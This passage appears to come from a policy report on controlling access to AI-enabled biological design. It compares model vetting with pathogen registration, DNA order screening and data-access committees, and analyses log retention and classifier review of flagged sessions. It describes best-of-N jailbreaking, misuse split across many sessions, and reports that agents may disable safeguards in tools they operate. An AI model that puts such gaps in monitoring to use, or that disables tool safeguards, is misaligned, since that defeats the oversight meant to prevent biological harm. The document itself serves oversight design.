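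Checks on legitimacy also raise a fairness concern, because they tend to favour established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, especially in the Global South. NTI argues in part that open models aren't equally accessible either, since a free download is of little use to someone without the computers or skills to run it, and a hosted tool can reach more people. This is a good argument for APIs at levels 1 and 2, which anyone may use. It is weaker at levels 3 and 4, where a little-known institute must still show that it is genuine. Carter and Butchello suggest flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person to make these decisions instead of an automated check.

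Vetting also costs money that academic developers rarely have. The smaller organisations in NTI's case studies mentioned hosting and legal fees, and staff would have to keep checking users for years after the original grant ended. NTI wants funders to pay for shared platforms that would do this work for many models, but foreign scientists may not want to depend on a platform run by a US government laboratory. One interviewee also said that some researchers may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation, and the framework has no real solution to this.

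These objections support light checks for most tools, as NTI proposes. They are less persuasive against restricting the few level 4 models, which could cause the most harm and probably have few legitimate users.

### GPT-6 as a protein designer

All these proposals assume that dangerous design ability is found mainly in specialised models. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that this is becoming less true. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced a preprint in which OpenAI's general-purpose models designed protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools.

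Protein designers usually choose a three-dimensional shape, find amino acid sequences that should fold into it, and use prediction software to pick the most promising ones to test in the laboratory. OpenAI tested the first two steps in separate experiments with its research partner, Onava.

For the shape experiment, OpenAI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 the structures of five medically important proteins and marked where a small protein should attach to each. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated the shapes, a specialised model called SolubleMPNN supplied the sequences, and other specialised models helped to choose candidates. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of the 322 candidates (10.9%) bound to their targets. Just over half of those 35 bound to the same target, and only one bound to another. OpenAI acknowledges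 that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, but these rates depend on how strictly a team filters its candidates and what it counts as binding.

In the sequence experiment, GPT-6.2 had to write new sequences for known shapes. Its success rate ranged from 75 of 88 attempts for one target to 8 of 59 for another. For three shapes that had never been published, 14 of 107 designs bound (13.1%). Those designs are the best evidence against simple memorisation, because the answers should not have been in the model's training data. In one case, two sequences that differed at 44 positions both showed signs of binding to the target.

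GPT-6.2 did better at redesigning working antibodies, which is easier than designing a protein from scratch. It redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind their target, and 128 of 182 versions (70%) still bound. For fragments based on five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound.

Results in the computer tests were more mixed. In MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of an unreleased internal model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. OpenAI calls that analysis preliminary. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion in computational measures of its designs. The general models were much worse than the specialised ESMFold2 at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* gives average scores of 0.26 for GPT-6.2,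 0.38 for the internal model and 0.93 for ESMFold2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

OpenAI acknowledges that it has not shown that a general model can take a protein from idea to laboratory without specialised help. A protein that binds to its target is also not necessarily a useful drug. The figures come from an OpenAI preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The company has not disclosed its biological training data, so outsiders can't rule out that memorisation explains some of the results. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, notes that Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, still considers specialised systems necessary for key stages. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised systems to keep an advantage on most individual tasks, according to Kasanmascheff's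 *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*.

Some support comes from outside the company. UA.News also reports that Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, tested general models on the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins in early November, and that Anthropic's latest Claude models beat specialised protein models. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that general models have an early ability to work out what a protein does from its sequence, but did not compare them with specialised methods.

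### Restricting only the specialised tools

If a government required vetting for every high-risk design model but not for general models, someone denied access to a design model could ask a general model to do part of the work directly. OpenAI's results suggest that for some tasks this would already be a reasonable substitute.

They could also ask it to operate a tool that remains freely available. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview have installed and run open-source protein design software in campaigns of one to two days, with no human input into design decisions. The models started from a detailed written protocol and produced binding proteins for 14 of the 15 targets that gave clear measurements.

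A general-purpose model might be able to rebuild a restricted tool from its published description. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an OpenAI model from June 2026 excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that such abilities could weaken rules that rely mainly on restricting individual tools or datasets. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable safeguards inside the tools they operate.

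Vetting users of specialised tools would still be worthwhile. None of OpenAI's laboratory experiments involved designing a pathogen or a genome, and the weak scores for structure prediction show that general models cannot yet replace every specialised step. A model trained on unpublished data about dangerous viruses would be especially hard for a general model to imitate, because the general model would lack that data. The new results are a stronger argument against restricting ordinary protein design tools, whose methods and training data are largely public.

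The move towards general models could also make some controls easier to apply. The strongest of these models run on their developers' computers, so a designer who uses GPT-6.2 instead of a downloaded program has an account that OpenAI can monitor and close. The designer also describes the task in words, so a safety check has more to examine than a sequence alone. But much of the relevant activity may happen in the code the model writes and the tools it operates, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring these as well as the conversation.

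This advantage will last only while the best general models stay hosted. If downloadable models reach the same level a few months later, as Epoch AI's estimate of their lag suggests, a user could run both the general model and the design software on a private machine. Vetting would then have to focus on what users can't download, such as unpublished pathogen data and the DNA needed to make a design.

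## Older approval systems for pathogens, DNA orders and sensitive data

To turn a dangerous design into a weapon, someone needs DNA, a pathogen or unpublished data. Other organisations controlled access to these before AI developers began to vet biologists. The US government approves the laboratories and individual staff who handle the most dangerous pathogens. DNA suppliers check their own customers. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), decides who may see the sensitive data behind a 2025 Microsoft paper. The approved laboratories report many incidents but very few serious ones, whereas almost all the DNA suppliers in a covert test shipped material they should have questioned.

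### The Federal Select Agent Program

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts 63 entries on the official list. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the programme that regulates them. Legis1 (2026), summarising a study by the Congressional Research Service, reports that no other single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity in the United States.

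Under the Select Agent Regulations, a laboratory must register before it can possess a select agent. The registration covers particular agents, activities and locations, and lasts for at most three years. The laboratory must apply to amend it before changing its activities, staff or ownership. The invented company Tarn Vaccines would have had to wait for approval before it started a project on a listed bird flu virus, and again before the company was sold. The published OpenAI terms require only a report. Prior approval keeps the registration accurate, but it would be slow for a company that often changes direction.

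The FBI also vets each person who needs access to a select agent, checking their name against criminal, immigration and other databases in a security risk assessment. The laboratory may not give them access until they have passed. In its report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 8,902 active assessments. Because a database check can't show what someone intends to do, laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents, the ones with the greatest potential for misuse, must also assess whether staff are suitable and continue to do so for as long as they have access.

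Laboratories must keep an inventory of their select agents and a record of who entered the storage areas. They need government authorisation to send an agent to another laboratory, so an approved scientist can't send one based only on their own judgement that the recipient is trustworthy. Government inspectors may visit without notice and copy the records.

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The CDC did 119, the Department of Agriculture's inspection service did 24, and the two did 53 together (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). That year the programme referred one laboratory to the agriculture department's enforcement branch and shared some matters with the FBI.

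Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the programme traced the other eight reports to record-keeping errors. Laboratories also reported 273 releases, such as spills or possible worker exposures. None led to illness, death or spread beyond the laboratory.

These figures are reassuring about accidents but are weaker evidence about theft, because a laboratory can report a theft only if it notices one. The eight false losses show that inventories contain mistakes, and an inventory that wrongly lists a vial as missing could also wrongly list one as present. Counting vials is also imperfect because microbes multiply, so the number of vials doesn't determine the amount of material. On the other hand, 273 reports with no resulting illness suggest that laboratories do report minor events. The law encourages attention to these events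 by requiring officials to send Congress the numbers every year, as they did in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021).

The Federal Select Agent Program aims to send each inspected laboratory a final report on the findings within 30 business days. In 2025 it issued 164 reports, took 19 business days on average and met the target for 88% of them, despite a lapse in funding for both departments (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

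The list of select agents may be a larger weakness than the inspections. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a Senate committee that the American system mainly considers risks to the researcher instead of risks to society. His testimony, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024), notes that the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, is a select agent but isn't in Tier 1. Inspectors can enforce the rules very well and still leave a dangerous agent poorly secured because the list ranks it too low.

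### How DNA suppliers check an order

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Gammack's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* gives a supplier's account of how these orders are checked. The company first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use, and then decides whether to make the DNA.

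Sequence screening has an advantage over a classifier that checks questions to a chatbot, because the supplier can examine the exact sequence the customer wants. The supplier can also hold an order for days while someone makes enquiries. But each supplier can screen only what the customer orders from it.

Gammack writes that most systems work when a threat resembles a known one but become less reliable when AI redesigns a sequence while preserving its function. Fourth Eon is trying to address this problem with function-based screening.

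For a long time, American law hardly regulated these sales. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that the select agent rules cover DNA that can directly produce an infectious virus or that encodes a functional toxin. In 2006, when a federal advisory board examined the subject, the only viral genomes covered were those easiest to turn into a virus. The government issued voluntary guidance for other orders, and the industry's trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, based a common protocol on it.

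Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, who may then buy from a competitor that doesn't screen.

### The covert test

In October 2023, Esvelt's team ordered DNA from the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval. The buyer had no ties to influenza research. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the DNA, and Esvelt testified that the team received enough to make the virus three times over. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reports that the team also obtained the genetic material for the toxin ricin.

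Neither the team nor the companies broke any law, because the select agent rules did not cover the DNA. That makes the result worse in one respect, since a supplier could have legally filled every order.

The "36 of 38" figure does not separate companies whose software missed the sequence from companies whose staff noticed it and accepted the customer anyway, and the two failures would need different remedies. It also covers one team's orders at one time, and suppliers may have improved since. Still, a 95% failure rate is unlikely to be bad luck. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), written for the non-profit funder Sentinel Bio, sets a goal for 2030 that suppliers in 2023 were far from meeting, which is that 90% of them should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

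The industry mostly responded by asking for regulation. Esvelt told the senators that the trade group had already asked Congress for rules. He said its members don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but have nobody to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate. Gammack also wants national standards, with real consequences for companies that ignore them.

The reply explains part of the failure, because a supplier in California can't easily judge whether an unfamiliar institute has a good reason to study a particular virus. But it doesn't explain why so many companies apparently gave a customer with no connection to influenza research the benefit of the doubt and shipped the order. Esvelt proposed an independent board that would decide which laboratories should have access to which agents and sequences. A supplier could then look up an answer instead of guessing,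 although someone would still have to check that the customer belonged to the approved laboratory.

### From voluntary checks to enforceable rules

The American government first tied screening of DNA orders to research funding in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that follow the framework. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and they finished on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

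The replacement policy requires much stronger evidence of compliance. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test screening systems and suppliers with simulated attacks, whereas the earlier rules relied on a patchwork of self-attestation. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

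The policy also changes who reports suspicious orders. The verified screening system will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier will report any concerns it can't resolve. A supplier can therefore no longer dismiss a warning in private to keep a customer. An AI developer that reviews its own customers' flagged conversations can still do this unless another rule or contract prevents it.

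Benchtop machines are harder to control because a laboratory that owns one doesn't need a supplier to make its DNA. The new policy requires the machine not to run any job unless a verified screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. This resembles real-time blocking, but on hardware that the customer owns.

The main gap is that the rules apply only where federal money is involved. Private companies and individuals without it may buy from anyone, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives several experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do its work in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the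 rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old machines but doesn't require it. Esvelt welcomed the policy, though he thinks some of its key terms are still vague. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

Congress could extend the rules to every supplier. A bill introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It also provides for audits and adversarial tests (AEI, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials supported mandatory screening and record keeping in an open letter (GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).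 NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next session.

Europe has moved in the same direction. The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may follow American rules before any treaty requires it, because they want to sell to American customers. Foreign AI developers could adopt American vetting rules for the same reason, though a developer that serves its home market would feel less pressure to do so.

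Monrad and colleagues caution that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough as a standalone safeguard, and that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless developers update them. They still support screening, but say they would give it lower priority if it stopped working. Advances in AI may weaken a model's safeguards and DNA screening at the same time, which makes it less safe to assume that a DNA supplier will catch an order that follows from a model's bad answer.

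### Microsoft's sensitive data and IBBIS

Microsoft faced an access problem when its researchers studied whether AI protein design tools could defeat DNA screening. They generated thousands of variants of known toxins on a computer and worked with four DNA synthesis companies to find and repair weaknesses in existing screening software. The work appeared in *Science* in 2025. According to a summary, *The Paraphrase Project*, the updated software can flag proteins of concern even after design tools have altered their sequences.

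Other scientists needed the data and code to check the paper, but the same files could have helped someone evade screening. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team let IBBIS decide who could have them. Researchers give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The team sorted the material into tiers by hazard, so that a person who needs only a summary doesn't receive the software. Approved users sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before they receive anything.

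The plan also provides for later changes, which OpenAI's published terms for biology research mostly leave to the customer. IBBIS can release material more widely once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer do the job. The arrangement is too new to have a track record like that of the Select Agent Program. An applicant who has received the files could also copy them, whatever the agreement says.

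IBBIS is independent of Microsoft but not of the research. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS among the contributors, so a scientist who doubted the paper would have to ask a co-author's employer for the data. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has turned away a critic, and few people outside the field would have had the expertise to review requests. But a reviewer with less connection to the research would be preferable when the applicant wants to find fault with it. The people who control access can also change, as can those who receive it. Alexanian has since moved to Sentinel Bio, where she leads the DNA security programme.

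### When the developer doesn't decide

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from the customers they approve, or hope to, but they also suffer if one of those customers causes a disaster. An outside body such as IBBIS can refuse a famous company more easily because it has no sale to lose. It may also be too cautious, because it gets blamed for approving a dangerous customer and gains little from approving a safe one.

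A shared reviewer could also save effort. A vaccine institute that wants GPT-Rosalind, Mythos and a restricted design model now has to pass each developer's review separately, and a group that one developer rejects can try the next. A shared reviewer could approve the institute for several developers and warn all of them if the institute's ownership changed. But one wrong approval would give access to several models instead of one.

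The reviewer would know only what the laboratory promised, while the developer would see only what it asked. Someone has to compare the two to detect that an institute approved for cancer research is asking about viruses. In the Select Agent Program, one authority holds the registration and can also inspect the laboratory. With IBBIS, nobody watches what a researcher does with the files after delivery. An outside reviewer for hosted models would need regular reports from the developer, and customers with confidential research might object to a second organisation receiving them.

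Another advantage of government approval is that it is backed by law. Someone who possesses a select agent without registration can go to prison, while a customer who misuses an AI model mainly risks losing the account, unless the misuse is itself a crime. Anthropic's work with the American government on its life sciences programme gives officials a role in the decision, but this is not equivalent to a statutory licence with inspectors.

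### A vial can be counted, an answer can be copied

Much of the Select Agent Program would transfer to a hosted model with little change. A developer could approve named individuals, let approvals expire after a fixed term and require permission before a change of owner or purpose. It could publish the number of customers, refusals and incidents every year. It could also treat reports of small incidents as routine, as the pathogen laboratories apparently do, so that a customer wouldn't fear losing access over one shared password. The covert test of DNA suppliers suggests that outsiders should also test the developer's vetting by covertly applying for access, because 36 companies would presumably have described their checks as adequate before that test.

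An inspector visits a laboratory only occasionally, and a supplier cannot see what happens to the DNA after shipping it. A developer that stores conversations has the advantage of a record of every question and answer, and it can close an account within minutes.

Inventory checks on pathogens have no equivalent for a model's answers. A laboratory can notice that a vial is missing, search for it and sometimes recover it, as one did in 2024. When a user copies an answer, the original stays where it was, and the developer may know what the model wrote but not how many people now have it. Confiscating copies doesn't work either, because the user may have memorised the important part.

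The select agent list is also hard to reproduce for AI models. Inspectors can ask whether a freezer contains any of the 63 agents and toxins on the list. Nobody has a comparable list of dangerous answers, so a developer has to judge each request in context, within seconds. A DNA supplier can hold an order for a few days and telephone the customer's institution. Developers could do the same with the few riskiest requests, holding the answer until a person has checked the project. Researchers would dislike the wait, but they already accept it when they order DNA.

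## What is logged, who can read it and what review can catch

A developer that hosts a model can record every question and answer, but an investigator would also need the laboratory's record of what its scientists did with the answers, and some records held by the operators of connected databases. OpenAI normally deletes the monitoring logs for its API after 30 days, and some customers can keep their prompts out of those logs. Even with complete records, reviewers might have to go through about a thousand false alarms for each harmful session they found, because harmful sessions are so rare.

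### Records at the developer, the laboratory and the tool operator

OpenAI's developer documentation describes two kinds of data stored from API customers. Abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, answers and information derived from them, such as a classifier's output. Application state is the data a feature needs to work, such as an earlier conversation or an uploaded file. OpenAI also collects account information and usage statistics, which would presumably show when a customer added or removed a user.

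These records last for different lengths of time. Uploaded files can stay until the customer deletes them, but the temporary container in which a model runs code disappears when it expires. An investigator might therefore find a conversation in which the model compared two virus genomes, but not the script it used.

The customer's records show who held which role and when an administrator removed them, and may also contain the data the model analysed. OpenAI advises GPT-Rosalind customers to keep large datasets in their own storage and have the model run targeted steps over them, so OpenAI's logs could include a conclusion about a genome without the genome. Only the laboratory's notebooks and purchase records can show whether an answer was used in an experiment. OpenAI requires a review by a qualified person for GPT-Rosalind-6, which would be a good time to record who approved what, but Infobae's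 account of the rule mentions no duty to keep such a record.

Connected tools create more records. OpenAI warns that data sent to outside services falls under those services' retention policies. A database operator might keep a query for years or discard it immediately, and OpenAI can't recover what the operator has deleted.

### Rebuilding one session

Suppose an approved laboratory discovers that someone used a colleague's login to ask about a dangerous virus. To reconstruct the session, an investigator would need at least these log fields.

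| Subject | Fields | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| User | Name, organisation, workspace, role at the time, sign-in method and location | Developer and customer |
| Approval | Approved use, access tier, version of the terms in force | Developer |
| Model | Version, instructions and settings, active safeguards, available tools | Developer |
| Conversation | Each prompt, answer and refusal with its time, session and request identifiers, uploaded files | Developer |
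| Actions | Each tool call with its input and result, code the model ran, versions of the files it read | Developer, customer and tool operator |
| Alarms | Classifier scores and version, the reviewer's decision and reasons | Developer |
| Use of the answer | Who checked it, which experiment or DNA order followed | Customer |

The settings are easy to overlook, but an investigator would need them to work out which requests the model would have refused on the day of a session. The weights would not be enough, because GPT-Rosalind-6 reportedly has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. The classifier's version also matters, because after an update in September it might flag a session that it did not flag in June.

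The holders also need a shared identifier to link their records. OpenAI already asks customers who report an API fault to supply the request ID. A laboratory that copied this ID into its notebook could later match an experiment to the exact answer it was based on. Without the ID, an investigator would have to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several people use the model at once.

A complete log can still name the wrong person. If a statistician at Tarn Vaccines, an invented company, borrowed a scientist's password, every record of the statistician's activity would carry the scientist's name.

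### How OpenAI reviews GPT-Rosalind activity

OpenAI does not block GPT-Rosalind-5.5's answers in real time, so when the model fails to refuse misuse, OpenAI can catch it only after the user has the answer. OpenAI says in the June system card that it looks for signs of biological weaponisation, malicious cyber activity, unauthorised access and use that is materially inconsistent with the approved purpose.

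OpenAI's process draws on automated classifiers, indicators for the account or the whole organisation, and information from the customer. The card gives no examples of these indicators, but a login from an unexpected country or a sudden jump in use would fit. Specialists also review potentially high-risk activity "where available", so it is unclear whether a biologist examines every serious flag or only some. OpenAI says the process depends on how the customer has deployed the model and on what information OpenAI has. This matters because a specialist can do little with a conversation that OpenAI did not store.

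OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the methods the company uses across its products include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Blocklists and hash-matching work best on material already identified, so they would probably miss a newly worded biology question. A reasoning model is more promising because it can use the whole exchange to assess what the user is trying to do.

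Reviewers then weigh the activity's risk against its apparent purpose and check whether it fits the approved use. For example, a question about growing a coronavirus in human cells would fit an antiviral project but look odd at a company approved for cancer imaging. But someone at the antiviral laboratory may have bad intentions, and the imaging company may have started a new project without updating its application. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack, though it is a good reason to ask the customer about the work.

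If OpenAI remains concerned, it can request information, narrow access or revoke it, as it can when a partner changes. The card presents these as options, so OpenAI could presumably go straight to revocation after a clear attempt to make a weapon. The card sets no deadline for a customer's reply and doesn't specify whether the customer keeps access in the meantime. Asking for information also works badly if the person who replies is the one under suspicion, which could easily happen in a small laboratory.

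Infobae's account of GPT-Rosalind-6 mentions no change to this process, but reviewers have more to watch for because OpenAI now treats the model as Critical in cybersecurity. A harmful session on an approved biology account might involve only cyber activity. OpenAI had already promised to investigate cyber activity that seems out of line with a customer's life sciences work.

### How long the records last

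OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. A customer that discovers in June that a stranger used an account in April would normally find that the logs had been deleted. By comparison, the new American policy on synthetic DNA requires suppliers to keep their records for at least eight years. Laboratory work can also take longer than 30 days. The novices in the 2025 trial spent eight weeks on their tasks, so logs from their first few weeks would have been deleted before they finished.

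Eligible API customers can ask OpenAI for one of two stricter arrangements. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their prompts and answers out of the monitoring logs. Zero data retention does the same and also prevents the main API services from storing responses for later use. Even with zero data retention, some features, including uploaded files and saved conversations, still store data when a customer uses them. OpenAI also retains images that may show child sexual abuse under either arrangement.

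Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself activate zero data retention or Enhanced Privacy, an option OpenAI's help page mentions but does not define. These protections depend on the customer's product, agreement and workspace settings, so two approved companies could use the same model and leave very different records.

Enterprise customers generally have more choice than academic ones over how their data is handled. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can set how long the company keeps their data, and customers can control their own encryption keys. ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, offers custom retention periods, according to Sonoma State University's *How does OpenAI ensure data privacy and security for educational institutions?* The Rosalind Academic Plan doesn't automatically include either set of options. It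 also has no API access, so a laboratory on the plan probably can't get zero data retention.

This makes it easier for OpenAI to investigate a university laboratory's conversations than those of a drug company with zero data retention. It also gives a principal investigator a reason to read the plan's data terms before anyone uploads patient records.

Under zero data retention, automated systems still evaluate each interaction as it happens and can raise an alert. But OpenAI staff can't read the exchange that triggered the alert, so they can't tell whether it was a false alarm. They also can't run an improved classifier over old conversations, or find out what an intruder learned from a stolen account. If the customer kept a copy, the investigation depends on the customer's cooperation.

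### Confidential research and the compromises on offer

Customers have good reasons to object to storage. A drug company's prompts may contain unpublished sequences or reveal the disease target it plans to pursue, and a hospital may have promised patients not to share their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. Storage also creates a biosecurity risk, because a permissive model's saved answers about dangerous viruses would be worth stealing.

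These arguments are stronger against letting a developer's staff read everything than against keeping any record. Patient data does not always rule out keeping records either, since customers who have signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement can process protected health information under some arrangements in which the company retains data.

OpenAI now offers three compromises for the API.

| Arrangement | Location of the content | What OpenAI's staff can see |
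|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The category and severity of an alert |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on infrastructure OpenAI manages | No content, unless the law requires human review |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI, for content its classifiers flag | The flagged content |

Private Safety Processing lets automated systems look for patterns across related conversations without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it. The customer can then share the relevant text with OpenAI to appeal a decision or help with an investigation. OpenAI announced a preview in August 2026 and planned to begin the rollout in September.

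This works well when an honest company has one rogue employee, because its security team holds the evidence and has a strong reason to check it. It works less well when whoever controls the storage is involved, because they could withhold the text or perhaps delete it. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement what it would do in that case.

Private Retention keeps a sealed record on OpenAI's infrastructure, which makes the logs harder for a customer to tamper with. But OpenAI's August plan for this kind of storage gave customers control of the encryption keys, so the company might need a suspect organisation's help to read the logs.

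Safety Retention is close to what an investigator would want, because staff can read the flagged exchanges without reading the rest. OpenAI may impose it on a customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. However, OpenAI must tell the customer in writing beforehand, and the notice could reach the person it wants to investigate. Safety Retention also preserves only what a classifier flags, so by the time one conversation is flagged, earlier ones may already be gone.

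### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's initial rule was firmer. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which took effect on 9 June 2026, required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Customers with zero data retention had to give it up to use either model. If a customer used the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the data stayed in the customer's environment there.

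Anthropic's employees can read a conversation only if it is flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. Even then, only a small group of approved reviewers can read it, using software that prevents them from copying or exporting the text. Every access is recorded in a tamper-proof log, and eligible customers can get their own access logs. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

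Anthropic's reason for retaining data is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will get an answer. The attack is obvious from the whole series, though each attempt may look like an isolated mistake. Anthropic expected the policy to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

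Less than three months later, Anthropic changed course for its general model. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that will keep the data in the customer's own cloud, and TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that automated monitoring will run there. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

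During this interval, some Fable customers have less monitoring than Anthropic considered necessary in June. Anthropic notes that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The risk for biology is limited because Fable's classifiers pass most professional questions to a weaker model.

Anthropic loosens biology safeguards for approved life scientists who use Mythos but still keeps their conversations for 30 days by default. This is sensible because later review may be the only chance to notice a harmful answer. OpenAI sets no comparable minimum retention period for GPT-Rosalind on its help page. If an approved API customer obtained zero data retention without Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would not block a harmful answer beforehand and would have no text to review afterwards. Anthropic's rule suits a less restricted biology model better, although 30 days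 is still a short time to notice a slow project.

### A million sessions, ten of them harmful

In a made-up example, approved users hold 1,000,000 sessions with a biology model, 10 of which are harmful. A classifier flags 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gives neither rate for its own classifiers.

On average, the classifier catches 9.5 of the 10 harmful sessions. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 10,000, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. If a specialist needs 15 minutes for each flag, reviewing them all takes about 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work.

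Catching more of the harmful sessions would barely change this. A classifier that caught all 10 would still raise the same 10,000 false flags, whereas one with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise 1,000.

A developer can also add a second stage, perhaps a slower reasoning model that reads each flagged session in full. Suppose it forwards to staff 90% of the harmful sessions it reads and 5% of the harmless ones. Staff could then compare these sessions with each customer's approved use. Suppose this clears 80% of the remaining harmless sessions, such as a flu-vaccine company's questions about flu, but also 10% of the remaining harmful ones.

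| Stage | Harmless sessions still flagged | Harmful sessions still flagged | Specialist hours for what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 10,000 | 9.5 | 2,500 |
| Second review | 500 | 8.6 | 127 |
| Comparison with approved use | 100 | 7.7 | 27 |

The specialists' work falls by 99%, and about one in 14 of the remaining flags is real. But the system now misses 2.3 harmful sessions on average instead of 0.5. Because a missed session could help someone build a weapon, a developer might reasonably pay for more specialist hours and clear fewer flags automatically.

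The second stage may also remove fewer false flags than the table suggests. The 5% figure depends on the second reviewer recognising harmless sessions that the first wrongly flagged. If both reviewers tend to flag ordinary virology, the second might pass on half of the false flags, leaving 5,000.

When reviewers check sessions against a customer's approved use, they are most likely to clear a malicious employee in a laboratory approved to study dangerous viruses, because that employee's sessions can match the declared research. The employee also has the skills and equipment to use the model's answers. For such laboratories, a match with the approved use should count for less, and reviewers may need to know which project and which scientist a session belongs to.

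Zero data retention undermines both later stages unless they run automatically or the customer carries them out. OpenAI could still count the alerts, but its specialists would have no text to read.

### Misuse spread over many sessions

The calculation assumes that a harmful session looks harmful. According to Channel Insider, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. A user could split a biological project in the same way, asking about growing cells in one session and about assembling DNA and diagnosing a failed experiment in others.

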